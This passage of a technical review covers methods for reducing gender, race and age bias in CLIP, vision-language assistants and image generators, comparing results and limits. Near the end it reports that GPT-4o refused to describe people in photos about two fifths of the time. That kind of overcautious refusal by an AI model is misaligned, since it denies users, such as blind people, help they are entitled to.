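Each of these add-ons changes only the text embeddings or only the image embeddings. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that this is why general performance suffers, a problem they call over-debiasing. Suppose the embeddings of the word "nurse" and a photograph of a female nurse both have a component for "woman", which contributes to their similarity. If a correction removes that component only from the word's embedding, the two embeddings no longer match as well.

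CLIP-clip, an earlier method, does not solve the problem either. It finds the positions in the image embeddings that carry the most information about gender and deletes them from both image and text embeddings. This assumes that both encoders store gender in the same positions. Zhang and colleagues ran association tests on each encoder and found different biases. The image encoder significantly linked men with careers and women with family, while the text encoder's typical associations concerned science and race. The text encoder also linked gender with science in the opposite direction to the image encoder, where the link was weak.

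Which positions best predict gender also depends on the data. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) picked the 100 of 512 positions that best predicted gender in FairFace. They did the same for FACET, a collection of photographs that show people's bodies and surroundings and are labeled by occupation. Only 40 positions were on both lists.

Zhang and colleagues place one small module after both frozen encoders. The module estimates the part of any embedding that comes from the sensitive attribute, and the model subtracts that part. They train the module with two objectives.

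The alignment objective makes the part removed from an image correspond to the part removed from its matching text. It compares the text's part with a long list of recent text embeddings and the image's part with the matching image embeddings, turns each set of similarities into probabilities, and penalises differences between the two sets. The researchers chose this over the simpler method of making the two parts numerically equal, which they expected to discard background information and variety.

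The counterfactual objective takes a text such as "A photo of a female dancer" and swaps the gender half of the time. After the subtraction, the text, swapped or not, must match recent images in the same proportions as the original text did before. This moves the texts about male and female dancers closer together while keeping both close to pictures of dancers. The researchers did not create counterfactual images because of the computation required and because generated images may not be faithful.

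They also proposed a stricter evaluation. Most earlier studies trained and tested on the same collection of faces. Zhang and colleagues trained on FairFace and tested on FairFace, UTKFace and FACET, then repeated this with UTKFace as the training set. To summarise fairness and general ability in one number, they used the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and e^(−maximum skew), which is low if either part is low:

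ABLE = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/e^(−maximum skew))

The table shows gender results for a smaller CLIP model, with FairFace as the training set. "Biased prompts" is the method from *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), which needs no training and applies a projection only to the text embeddings.

| Correction | Max skew, FairFace | Max skew, UTKFace | Max skew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy | Right photo in top five, Flickr | ABLE |
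|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.3% | 85.5% | 73.9% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 | 68.0% | 83.0% | 77.6% |
| Biased prompts | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.1% | 86.1% | 73.8% |
| Align, then remove | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.1% | 84.3% | 78.4% |

On faces, the new method removed the most skew with little downside. If half the people in the pool are men, a skew of 0.218 means about 62% of the results show the favoured gender, and a skew of 0.080 means about 54%. But on FACET the skew fell by only 7%, so the correction had little effect on pictures that include bodies, clothes and surroundings. Age skew was also hard to reduce, even on FairFace, where it fell from 0.657 to 0.608.

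The damage from the older methods varies from model to model. In this model, CLIP-clip lost only 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet, while in another of similar size it lost 3.8. The new method's advantage also shrank in the largest model, where CLIP-clip matched it when both were trained and tested on FairFace, and beat it when both were trained and tested on UTKFace (0.075 against 0.110, where lower is better).

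Experiments with one objective at a time suggest that alignment helps, mainly for race. With both objectives, the race skew on FairFace fell from 0.528 to 0.353. Without alignment it fell only to 0.492, and without the counterfactual objective it rose to 0.540. For gender, alignment made little difference (the skew was 0.080 with it and 0.095 without). The module could also correct gender, age and race at once, but the effect was weaker. The ABLE score for race rose from 63.3% to 65.3%, compared with 69.1% when the module corrected race alone.

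### Finding the responsible attention heads

An add-on module works without examining or changing the encoder's internal components. Other methods first locate the components that carry an association and change only those. In a vision transformer, the final image embedding is a sum of contributions from the attention heads and other components, so a researcher can isolate one head's contribution and compare it with text embeddings as if it were an image embedding.

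*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines pictures that contradict an association, such as pictures of male nurses. It compares how much each attention head contributes when CLIP misclassifies these pictures and when it classifies them correctly. Heads that matter more in the errors probably encode the association with gender, while those that matter more in the correct answers probably encode the occupation.

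The method then changes both kinds of head without any training. It replaces the output of each gender head with that head's average over the dataset, so that it no longer varies from picture to picture. For the occupation heads, the researchers ask GPT-4o to list visual differences between the classes and turn the answers into directions u in the embedding space. They then double the part of each head's output z that lies along such a direction:

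new z = z + (part of z along u)

The test used generated pictures of men and women in 152 occupations, with the heads chosen beforehand using 25 other occupations. In the smallest of three models, the average gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 16.3 to 9.4 percentage points overall, and from 74 to 10 points for the ten occupations with the largest gaps. In the largest model, the average gap fell from 15.2 to 10.1 points overall, and from 67.7 to 27.4 points for the ten occupations with the largest gaps.

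Those ten figures somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because occupations chosen for their large gaps tend to include some whose gaps were partly due to chance. The test set has only about 17 pictures per gender for each occupation, so chance alone could produce gaps of around ten points. The overall averages after correction may therefore be close to the lowest values the test can show. The projection from biased prompts reached nearly the same overall averages (10.2 in the smallest model and 9.4 in the largest) but left larger gaps in the ten worst occupations.

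Switching off the same heads helped less reliably on real faces. In searches of FairFace for words such as "evil", it lowered the maximum skew from 0.313 to 0.168 in the smallest model, but only from 0.301 to 0.262 in the middle-sized one.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, found a much smaller effect on real photographs, using 25,416 FACET pictures of people in 42 occupations. The original model labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. To locate the bias, they checked whether each attention head's average output for an occupation was closer to words for a gender or to words for the occupation. They identified four of the 384 heads, all in the last three layers.

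Replacing the outputs of these four heads with their averages lowered the link between gender and predicted occupation from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. Replacing random heads from the same layers did not have this effect, which is good evidence that the four carry information about gender. But the reduction was only 5%, and the researchers chose the thresholds for selecting heads using the same pictures they tested on. The effect for age was weaker and less consistent. Yasser and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnosis and not a remedy, partly because it can push predictions towards another group.

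### Switching off features with a sparse autoencoder

A single head can mix several features, so other methods divide the embedding more finely. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert an embedding into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and to rebuild the embedding from that list. This sparsity tends to make each entry (often called a neuron) represent one recognisable feature.

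DebiasLens, a method by An and colleagues, attaches a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, text encoder or both. The researchers train the autoencoder on FairFace pictures or on captions about people, without group labels. They need labels only afterwards, to find "social neurons". A neuron qualifies for women, for example, if it is active in at least 90% of the examples of women but in fewer than 90% of the examples of men. For each group, they pick the qualifying neuron with the highest average activation and set it to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the embedding, and the model uses a mixture of 60% rebuilt and 40% original embedding.

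In a smaller CLIP model, changing the text encoder lowered the maximum gender skew on FairFace from 0.219 to 0.071 for adjectives and from 0.335 to 0.162 for occupations. Changing the image encoder instead lowered them to 0.142 and 0.215. In a larger model, changing the image encoder worked better, and changing the text encoder slightly increased the skew for activities.

A control experiment casts doubt on the explanation for these gains, at least for gender in the image encoder. The skew was 0.139 with the gender neurons switched off and 0.141 with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Most of the reduction must therefore come from passing the embeddings through the autoencoder, which reconstructs them imperfectly, rather than from switching off the neurons the method located. The chosen neurons mattered more for age (0.832, against 0.958 with random neurons off) and race (0.558 against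 0.610).

The loss in performance depends on how much of the rebuilt embedding the model uses. An and colleagues measured this loss on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Share of rebuilt embedding (image encoder) | Max gender skew | ImageNette accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.188 | 99.5% |
| 40% | 0.162 | 99.0% |
| 60% | 0.142 | 97.5% |
| 80% | 0.117 | 88.6% |
| 100% | 0.106 | 59.1% |

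The small loss at 60% means five times as many errors, because the test is so easy. The change did less harm to the assistant LLaVA. At 60%, the share of questions on which its answers differed significantly between men and women fell from 62% to 50%, and its score on a general test stayed about the same (1,454 against 1,440). With only the rebuilt embedding, the share fell to 41%, but the general score dropped to 1,152.

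Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, found a larger loss of performance on CelebA. Switching off gender features and rebuilding the embedding lowered the maximum skew only from 0.294 to 0.263, while the AUC for the worst group fell from 0.755 to 0.528, barely better than guessing. They got better results by using the autoencoder only to find a gender direction, which they then removed from the original embedding. One version of this method kept the worst-group AUC nearly unchanged at 0.752 and lowered the maximum skew to 0.261, a reduction of 11%. Each new CLIP-style model also needs its own autoencoder.

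### A correction without training

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, calculate a correction directly, without training or labelled pictures. For a query such as "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes several versions for each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor" for men. The researchers average the embeddings for each group and take the difference between the averages. Because "doctor" appears in every version, most of its meaning cancels out, and the difference mainly represents gender. Some earlier projection methods removed the group embeddings themselves, which also removed part of the meaning of "doctor".

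The method then decides how much of the gender part to remove. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. Let a be the length of the part along the gender direction and b the length of the rest, so that a² + b² = 1. The corrected embedding keeps a length x along the gender direction, somewhere between 0 and a, and the rest expands to bring the total back to 1. Two quantities then compete:

gender left over = x

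distance from the original = 1 − xa − b√(1 − x²)

The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. Removing all of the gender part (x = 0) gives the largest distance, 1 − b, and changing nothing (x = a) gives the most leftover gender. Lian and colleagues choose the x at which both quantities are the same fraction of their largest values. This condition has an exact solution, which gives the method its name:

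x = (E − b√(E² − a²)) / (E² + b²), where E = a + (1 − b)/a

The method is designed to weaken an association rather than erase it. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, then x is 0.24. The gender part shrinks by 60%, and the distance from the original is 0.08, compared with 0.20 if the gender part were removed completely. When the gender part starts out small, the formula keeps about 38% of it.

The guarantee concerns these distances. It limits how far each embedding moves, and it also limits how much the similarity between any image and text can change:

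change in similarity ≤ √(2 × image distance) + √(2 × text distance)

This limit is loose. If the gender part has a length of 0.2 in both embeddings, the formula allows the similarity to change by up to 0.25. A change that large could reorder most search results, since the average similarity between prompts and pictures in Lian and colleagues' test of image generation was only about 0.33. The researchers state that the guarantee does not cover accuracy or search performance. It also does not ensure that the groups will appear equally often in the results. The evidence on all three comes from experiments.

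The table shows their results for image search with a larger CLIP model. FairerCLIP is a trained method that reduces the statistical dependence between embeddings and sensitive attributes. The skew is for gender on Flickr and for combinations of gender and skin tone on COCO.

| Correction | Training | Right photo in top five, Flickr | Max skew, Flickr | Right photo in top five, COCO | Max skew, COCO |
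|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.0% | 0.203 | 83.8% | 0.134 |
| Prompt array | yes | 87.2% | 0.129 | 77.2% | 0.128 |
| FairerCLIP | yes | 87.9% | 0.122 | 76.8% | 0.102 |
| CLIP-clip | no | 87.7% | 0.117 | 76.1% | 0.099 |
| Biased prompts, calibrated | no | 85.3% | 0.143 | 75.2% | 0.138 |
| Closed-form solution | no | 90.4% | 0.118 | 81.1% | 0.101 |

The closed-form solution reduced the skew about as much as the best alternative and preserved search performance better than any of the alternatives. Lian and colleagues found no systematic fairness advantage for methods that use training or labelled pictures. An and colleagues' results for occupations on FairFace are consistent with this. Bend-VLM, which adjusts the embeddings for each query without fine-tuning, had the lowest skew at 0.102, while SANER, a trained add-on, reached 0.145.

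Training may work better than these tables show. Lian and colleagues used everyday photographs to test add-ons trained on cropped faces, which puts the add-ons at a disadvantage, and they did not test DeAR, DebiasLens or the method of Zhang and colleagues. Classifying occupations on FACET was hard for every method they tried. For the occupation with the largest gender gap, the original model recognised one gender 49.8 percentage points more often than the other. The closed-form solution reduced this gap to 47.5 points and the best method reduced it to 47.3, while with FairerCLIP it was 50.1.

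Training gives the clearest gain on a fixed task with labelled examples. On Waterbirds, Yeo and colleagues trained a small classifier on CLIP's embeddings, giving more weight to pictures misclassified after a first round of training. In their smallest model, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, about the same as correcting the attention heads without training (73.3%). Combining the two methods raised it to 86.4%. They did not report results for this combination on occupations.

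## Fine-tuning assistants that answer questions about images

An assistant's stereotypes can come from its image encoder or its language model. Ramos and colleagues found only a weak link between an encoder's bias and the assistant's, so correcting the encoder alone may change little. Most attempts to correct assistants therefore work on the language model. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* measured gender bias in 22 open assistants with 1 to 34 billion parameters, then tried five corrections on five of them.

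### Questions that a photograph cannot answer

The researchers took 1,000 photographs from each of five sets, with equal numbers of men and women and no children or teenagers. To exclude pictures that hint at a job, they asked another assistant whether it could recognise a job in each picture and dropped those where the probability of "yes" exceeded 25%. This removed nearly half of the PATA scenes.

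Each question concerned one of 20 personality traits, 21 work skills or 40 occupations. For example, the researchers asked whether the person was arrogant, could work under pressure or would be better suited to be a nurse. The assistant chose between "yes", "no" and "unsure", and the order and wording of these options varied. "Unsure" is the best answer to all of these questions, but 12 of the 22 assistants chose it less than 15% of the time. Some larger assistants did better, and InternVL2-26B chose it 57% of the time.

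For each trait, skill or occupation, the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for men and for women. They counted the item as biased if a t-test found a difference with p < 0.001. An assistant's bias score is the share of items counted as biased.

The assistants associated most of the negative traits with men and most of the skills with women, except "lead" and "work under pressure". Their associations for occupations largely matched the American labour market, although they linked "cleaner" with men, who hold only about 12% of such jobs. Some of the newest and most capable assistants had the strongest occupational bias. Three InternVL2 models had a significant gender gap for more than 80% of occupations.

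The score counts gaps without measuring their size. A t-test compares the gap with the spread of answers within each gender. Each set has 500 photographs of each gender, so a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to count. If training moved every answer nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, the gap and the spread would both shrink tenfold and the score would stay the same. A lower score therefore means that gender explains less of the remaining variation, and the score can be high even when the gaps are tiny.

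### A loss that aims for fifty-fifty

Four of the five corrections use the same loss:

loss = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

Suppose an assistant gives "yes" a probability of 80%, "no" 15% and "unsure" 5%. The loss is |0.80 − 0.50| + |0.15 − 0.50| = 0.65. It reaches zero only when "yes" and "no" each have 50%, which leaves nothing for "unsure". An assistant certain of "unsure", the best answer, has a loss of 1, the same as one certain of "yes", the most stereotyped answer.

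The researchers chose this loss for practical reasons. Many assistants initially gave "unsure" little probability, and a loss that only lowered the probabilities of "yes" and "no" could have trained them to answer outside the given format. The chosen loss also needs no gender labels, because its target is the same for everyone.

In the examples the researchers show, training moved the probability of each of the three answers towards a third, so "unsure" became more likely even though the loss discourages it. They suggest that shuffling the options caused this. The assistant answers with a letter, and the letter for "yes" changes between questions, so training evened out the probabilities of A, B and C regardless of what they stood for. This would harm the assistant's answers to any multiple-choice question, including those with a clear answer.

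### Five methods compared

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights in the language model's transformer blocks. LoRA keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. The researchers used a rank of 128, which is the width of the narrow matrices. At that rank, LoRA trains about 1 million numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, instead of 17 million. Prompt tuning trains even fewer numbers, in 20 vectors placed before the picture and the question in the model's input.

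Pruning deletes parts of the language model. For each weight w, the researchers estimated

importance = |gradient of the loss with respect to w × w|

once for the bias loss and once for errors on MME, a general test. They removed the parts that mattered most for bias relative to MME. The absolute value hides the direction of the effect, however, so a part whose removal would increase the bias loss looks the same as one whose removal would reduce it.

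The fifth method adds a written instruction, such as a reminder not to judge people by their race, gender or age, without changing the model's weights.

For the four methods that involve the loss, the researchers used half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested on the other half, with new question wordings and different photographs. The table shows averages over the five assistants, with the share of biased items in the first three columns of figures and scores on general tests in the last three.

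| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1,774 | 0.50 |
| Written instructions | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1,728 | 0.48 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 762 | 0.39 |
| Pruning 10% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1,474 | 0.40 |
| Pruning 50% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 864 | 0.13 |
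| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1,470 | 0.43 |
| LoRA | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1,532 | 0.47 |

With ten test traits and five assistants, a score of 0.86 means 43 biased cases out of 50. Full fine-tuning reduced the count to 19, and LoRA reduced it to 28. The assistants had not been trained on the test traits, so they learned something more general than a list of approved answers. But full fine-tuning lowered the MMBench score by a quarter, while LoRA lowered it by about a tenth.

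Prompt tuning nearly eliminated the measured bias, but it left the assistants barely usable. Their MME score fell to 762, well below the score of about 1,050 that random answers would get on its yes-or-no questions. Pruning reduced ability more than LoRA did, even at 10%, and its effect on bias was erratic. The share of biased traits rose to 0.62 when the researchers removed 20% and fell to 0.30 at 40%.

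The researchers recommend LoRA for cautious correction and full fine-tuning for stronger correction. Such large drops in general scores may not be inevitable, since Cheng and colleagues updated all the weights in their counter-stereotype training and general scores changed little. Their training pictures came with correct answers, whereas training with the fifty-fifty loss includes no questions that the assistant should answer firmly.

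The averages also hide large differences between assistants. In InternVL2-8B, the most biased and most capable of the five, fine-tuning halved the share of biased traits and removed nearly all the measured bias for skills and occupations. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased to begin with, fine-tuning increased bias, and full fine-tuning increased it more than LoRA did. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning is too aggressive for a weakly biased model. Another possible explanation is that training reduced the spread of the answers more than the gap between men and women, so that more gaps became significant in the t-test even while they shrank. The published shares are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

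Written instructions had little effect, possibly because of their wording. *StereoTales* (2026) tested instructions on 23 language models that wrote stories, with no images involved. Asking the models to focus on fairness and objectivity made almost no difference, but explicitly telling them not to rely on stereotypes reduced harmful associations.

### Whether an even answer is a correction

An assistant that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability for everyone treats men and women alike. This is an improvement for a program that reads the probabilities, for example to rank job candidates, but someone who chats with the assistant sees only the answer it picks. If the probability of "yes" is 50.5% for men and 49.5% for women, an assistant that always picks the likelier answer will say "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, even though the probabilities differ by only one percentage point.

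The loss addresses only unequal treatment. Even without any gap, the assistant would still be making an unjustified guess about whether a stranger is arrogant. A fuller correction would teach it to say that the picture does not show the answer.

Some tests measure stereotyping directly. The text-only Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) asks each question in two forms, as *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes. In one, the context leaves the answer open, so "unknown" is correct, and in the other, the context supplies the answer. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) turned 12,640 of the open questions into generated pictures of two people who differ in one attribute, such as age or religion. An assistant might have to say which person was the secretary, with "unknown" as an option.

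All 23 open models chose "unknown" less often for pictures than for the equivalent text, by an average of 29 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B still chose "unknown" for 85% of the pictures, but LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose it for only 7%. Misreading the pictures does not explain the failure, since LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly identified which person had the attribute 93% of the time in a separate check. When the models picked a person from a picture, about 73% of their choices matched the stereotype.

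An assistant that split its answers evenly between the two people would show no stereotype in this test but would never answer correctly. Rezaei and colleagues also warn that a high share of "unknown" answers can reflect a general habit of abstaining. Their test cannot detect that habit because it has no questions with a known answer.

*Dr. No* (2026) shows that making an assistant abstain is easy, though its unanswerable questions do not concern stereotypes. The method adds a fixed bonus to the score of the abstention option just before the model chooses. A bonus of b multiplies that option's odds by e^b, so a bonus of 1 raises them 2.7-fold and one of 4 about 55-fold. With large bonuses, the models abstained on almost all the unanswerable questions but also on answerable ones. Bonuses between roughly 1 and 4 gave the best balance. A convincing correction for stereotypes would have to make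 the model abstain on unanswerable questions while still answering the answerable ones.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Later work trains assistants on better and worse answers. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B and minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ turns a score into a probability and β sets the strength. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the original model. A developer could use it to prefer "the picture does not show this" to a stereotype, which the fifty-fifty loss cannot do.

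In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) applied DPO to stereotypes about disability. They asked assistants to describe a person in a picture, once with a neutral prompt and once with the remark that the person may have a certain disability. The remark often led the assistant to invent feelings or limitations, for example by reading anxiety into dim office lighting. When a language model judge found such an invention, they used the neutral description as the preferred answer. The training pictures came from 1,045 COCO photographs that each show one person.

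Panda and colleagues report that DPO reduced unsupported inferences in InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B more than a written instruction did, and that it eliminated explicit stereotypes. However, the judge had found explicit stereotypes in only 0.2% and 1.3% of the models' original descriptions. Unsupported inferences were much more common, at 25% and 31%, but a specific written instruction alone lowered them to 2% and 5%, so DPO could improve on it by only a few percentage points.

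Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FairReason*, compared three kinds of training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B: ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, distillation, and reinforcement learning. In distillation, the assistant learns from the step-by-step reasoning of a stronger model, here OpenAI's o4-mini. In their reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the assistant writes five answers to each question and a rule scores them. Training then favours the answers that scored above the group's average:

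advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the five answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the question. An assistant that never says "unknown" would therefore have to learn to do so in some other way first.

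GRPO gave the best results on VLBiasBench, which uses pictures to test for social bias. Pan and colleagues then varied the share of bias questions in the training data, with reasoning problems making up the rest. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with two tests of mathematical reasoning on the right. Higher scores are better on all the tests.

| Training | Share of bias questions | VLBiasBench | Geometry3K | MathVerse |
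|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0% | 0.75 | 51.0 | 50.4 |
| Distillation | 20% | 0.80 | 45.7 | 46.2 |
| Distillation | 100% | 0.82 | 33.7 | 40.7 |
| GRPO | 0% | 0.78 | 70.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 20% | 0.82 | 63.5 | 47.0 |
| GRPO | 100% | 0.83 | 56.0 | 41.0 |

Making bias questions 20% of the training data gave most of the improvement in bias, and Pan and colleagues recommend that share. The decline in reasoning may come from having fewer reasoning problems rather than from learning about bias, because the total amount of data was fixed and every added bias question displaced a reasoning problem. The bias scores are also uncertain. A chart in the same paper puts Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 0.35 before training and 0.54 after GRPO on bias questions, far below the 0.83 in the table. The training and test questions also come from the same benchmark, which favours an assistant that has merely learned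 its format.

Results from text-only models are mixed. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) reports that DPO on 8,000 pairs of dialogues reduced gender bias in three language models, mainly on questions whose context did not determine the answer. In *BiasGRPO* (2026), DPO and two reinforcement learning methods hardly changed a small Llama model's gender score on BBQ. At best, the score went from 0.863 to 0.858.

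### Correcting the answer as the assistant writes it

Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the assistant generates text. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, let the assistant consider the same picture as if the person belonged to another group. For gender, the method works as follows:

1. Using 1,000 photographs per group, train a linear classifier to recognise gender from the assistant's internal representation of a picture. Its weights give a gender direction.
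2. For a new picture, shift the representation along this direction, away from the gender that the classifier recognises.
3. Run the language model on both the original and the shifted version, and find the layer at which their predictions for the next word differ most.
4. Combine the two predictions at that layer and choose the next word from the result, ignoring words that the original version considered implausible.

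The combination gives more weight to whichever version is less uncertain about a word, but this weighting seems to add little. Xiao and colleagues measure uncertainty as −p ln p, which cannot exceed 0.37, so at their standard setting each version's weight stays between 41% and 59%. Bias was slightly lower when they made the weights even more equal. Most of the benefit must therefore come from averaging the two versions and from the choice of layer. When they combined the versions at the final layer instead, a bias of 11.1 points remained in LLaVA-1.5, compared with 7.9 for the full method.

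The researchers tested the method on generated pictures of people at work, each in a male and a female version. The assistant had to choose between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary. Unlike the questions about traits, these questions have a correct answer. Bias is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities the assistant gives the same occupation for the two versions of a picture.

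| Assistant | Bias, before / after | Accuracy, before / after | MMBench, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 / 7.9 | 68.5% / 68.9% | 62.9% / 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 / 4.1 | 77.7% / 76.0% | 83.9% / 81.7% |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 / 9.1 | 76.1% / 78.8% | 82.6% / 82.4% |

The method did better than four alternatives that also work without retraining the assistant, including written instructions and a projection. It made answers about 40% slower. Xiao and colleagues did not compare it with fine-tuning. It lowered MMBench scores less than LoRA did in the five-method comparison, but that comparison used different assistants and bias measures. Xiao and colleagues also chose the strength of the shift separately for each assistant and benchmark, using a tenth of the test data, so a developer with a new task might see smaller gains.

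Individual examples show what the averages leave out. For one picture of a legal secretary, the original assistant gave the correct answer a probability of 94%, compared with 77% for the version with the other gender. After the correction, the figures were 76% and 82%. The gap shrank but changed direction, which the measure ignores, and the correct answer became less probable for the first picture. In another test, LLaVA-1.5 had to pick the face that fitted the word "terrorist". It chose Black people 39% of the time and White people 12%. The correction brought all four racial groups to between 21% and 29%. As with the fifty-fifty loss, the correction only spread the choices more evenly, and the assistant still labelled people as terrorists, which no face can justify.

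Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, change the assistant's attention so that its text depends more on the picture. They report large improvements, but their score measures only whether a gendered word matches the person, and it excludes descriptions without such words. The score can detect when an assistant calls a female guard a man, but not when it treats women as unsuited to be guards.

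### What is known about commercial assistants

The assistants these researchers corrected are all open models, and most are small. The five in the fine-tuning comparison have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and those Panda and colleagues trained have 2 and 3 billion. Outside researchers cannot apply counterfactual ensemble decoding to a closed commercial model, because the method requires access to the model's internal representations. Even the bias score based on t-tests requires answer probabilities, which companies generally do not provide for models such as GPT-4V and Gemini.

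Outsiders can still test how commercial assistants respond to prompts. Chen and colleagues did this and found gendered choices in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panda and colleagues included several commercial models in their test of descriptions, which used 1,800 pairs per model. They also measured the effect of a specific written instruction.

| Assistant | Unsupported inferences, before / after | Full or partial refusals, before / after |
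|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% / 4.0% | 0.2% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% / 1.3% | 2.1% / 0% |
| Grok-4 | 36.8% / 1.3% | 0.1% / 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% / 0% | 41.7% / 40.9% |

Three of these assistants speculated often but mostly stopped when the instruction told them to. They could limit their descriptions to what the picture showed but did not do so by default. GPT-4o rarely speculated, but it fully or partly refused to describe the person in about two fifths of cases, and the instruction hardly changed that. Refusing avoids a stereotyped description but fails a blind user who needs to know what is in the picture.

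## Fine-tuning image generators

An image generator's stereotype about nurses appears only over many pictures, when nearly all the nurses it draws are women. A single picture of a woman for "a photo of a nurse" is not a factual error, since many nurses are women, whereas an assistant that labels a photographed male nurse a doctor is wrong about a real person's job. To correct the generator's stereotype, a developer first has to choose a target distribution, the mix of people that the pictures should show.

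### Equal shares, real-world shares or the user's choice

Most researchers choose equal shares. *Debias Anything* (2026) does so for gender, age and race, and *EquiSteer* (2026) gives each of n groups a probability of 1/n. This target needs no statistics, and every group appears in every role. But each group's share depends on how the researchers divide people. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one of four classes, so they share a quarter of the pictures. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) uses only White, Black and Asian groups, and each receives a third.

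The main alternative to parity is to match real-world shares. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strike a POSE* that audits compare generated people with either parity or labour statistics. Pictures that match the statistics do not mislead anyone about who does a job today. Even this target would change a generator such as Qwen-Image, which drew every nurse as a woman. However, the shares differ between countries, and prompts rarely name a country. Matching them also reproduces any imbalance that past exclusion created.

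Shen and colleagues prefer to let the user decide, because views of fairness differ between issues and contexts. A recruiter might want parity for a poster, while a journalist might want the actual proportions. *LightFair* (2025), a method that corrects the text encoder, needs only one setting changed to reach an unequal target. But a user who sets nothing still receives some mix of people, so the developer has to choose a default.

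### Training towards a target

Before 2023, most corrections worked on the prompt. Fair Diffusion, a method from that year, adds a cue such as "male" or "female" at random when it recognises an occupation, which fails for occupations missing from its list. Shen and colleagues trained the generator itself, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each training step for gender works as follows:

1. The generator draws 24 pictures for one prompt, which puts an occupation into the template "a photo of the face of a …, a person".
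2. A detection program finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates the probability that it shows a woman.
3. The algorithm assigns a target gender to each picture so that the batch fits the chosen distribution with as little change as possible.
4. A loss function compares each picture with its target, and training adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the loss.

The algorithm assigns targets using random draws of 24 genders from the chosen distribution. It matches each draw to the pictures, giving "woman" to the faces that already look most like women. Suppose the chosen distribution is 50% women and the batch shows 20 men and four women. The tenth most feminine face gets "woman" in 85% of draws, and the eleventh in 73%. The method ignores targets with a confidence below 80%, so the ten most feminine faces get the target "woman", the ten most masculine get "man",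 and the four in between get none. The four women stay women, and six of the men have to change.

The complete loss has three parts:

loss = error against the targets + λ × change from the original picture + μ × distance from the nearest real face

The second part compares the picture with the one the generator produces from the same starting noise without fine-tuning. Its weight λ is 8 if that original picture already shows the target gender. Otherwise, λ is 1.6 for the surroundings and 0.32 for the face, which has to change the most.

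Training has to trace the loss back through every denoising step, and this is difficult because each step's output is the next step's input. If ε(t) is the noise that the network predicts at step t and θ stands for its weights, the exact gradient of the finished picture is

−Σ A(t) B(t) ∂ε(t)/∂θ

where A(t) is the step's direct weight in the result and B(t) describes how a change at that step passes through all the later ones. B(t) grows exponentially with the number of later steps, so the earliest steps drown out the rest. In a test with this gradient, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds. Shen and colleagues therefore set A and B to 1, which treats each step's input as fixed. With this change the loss fell.

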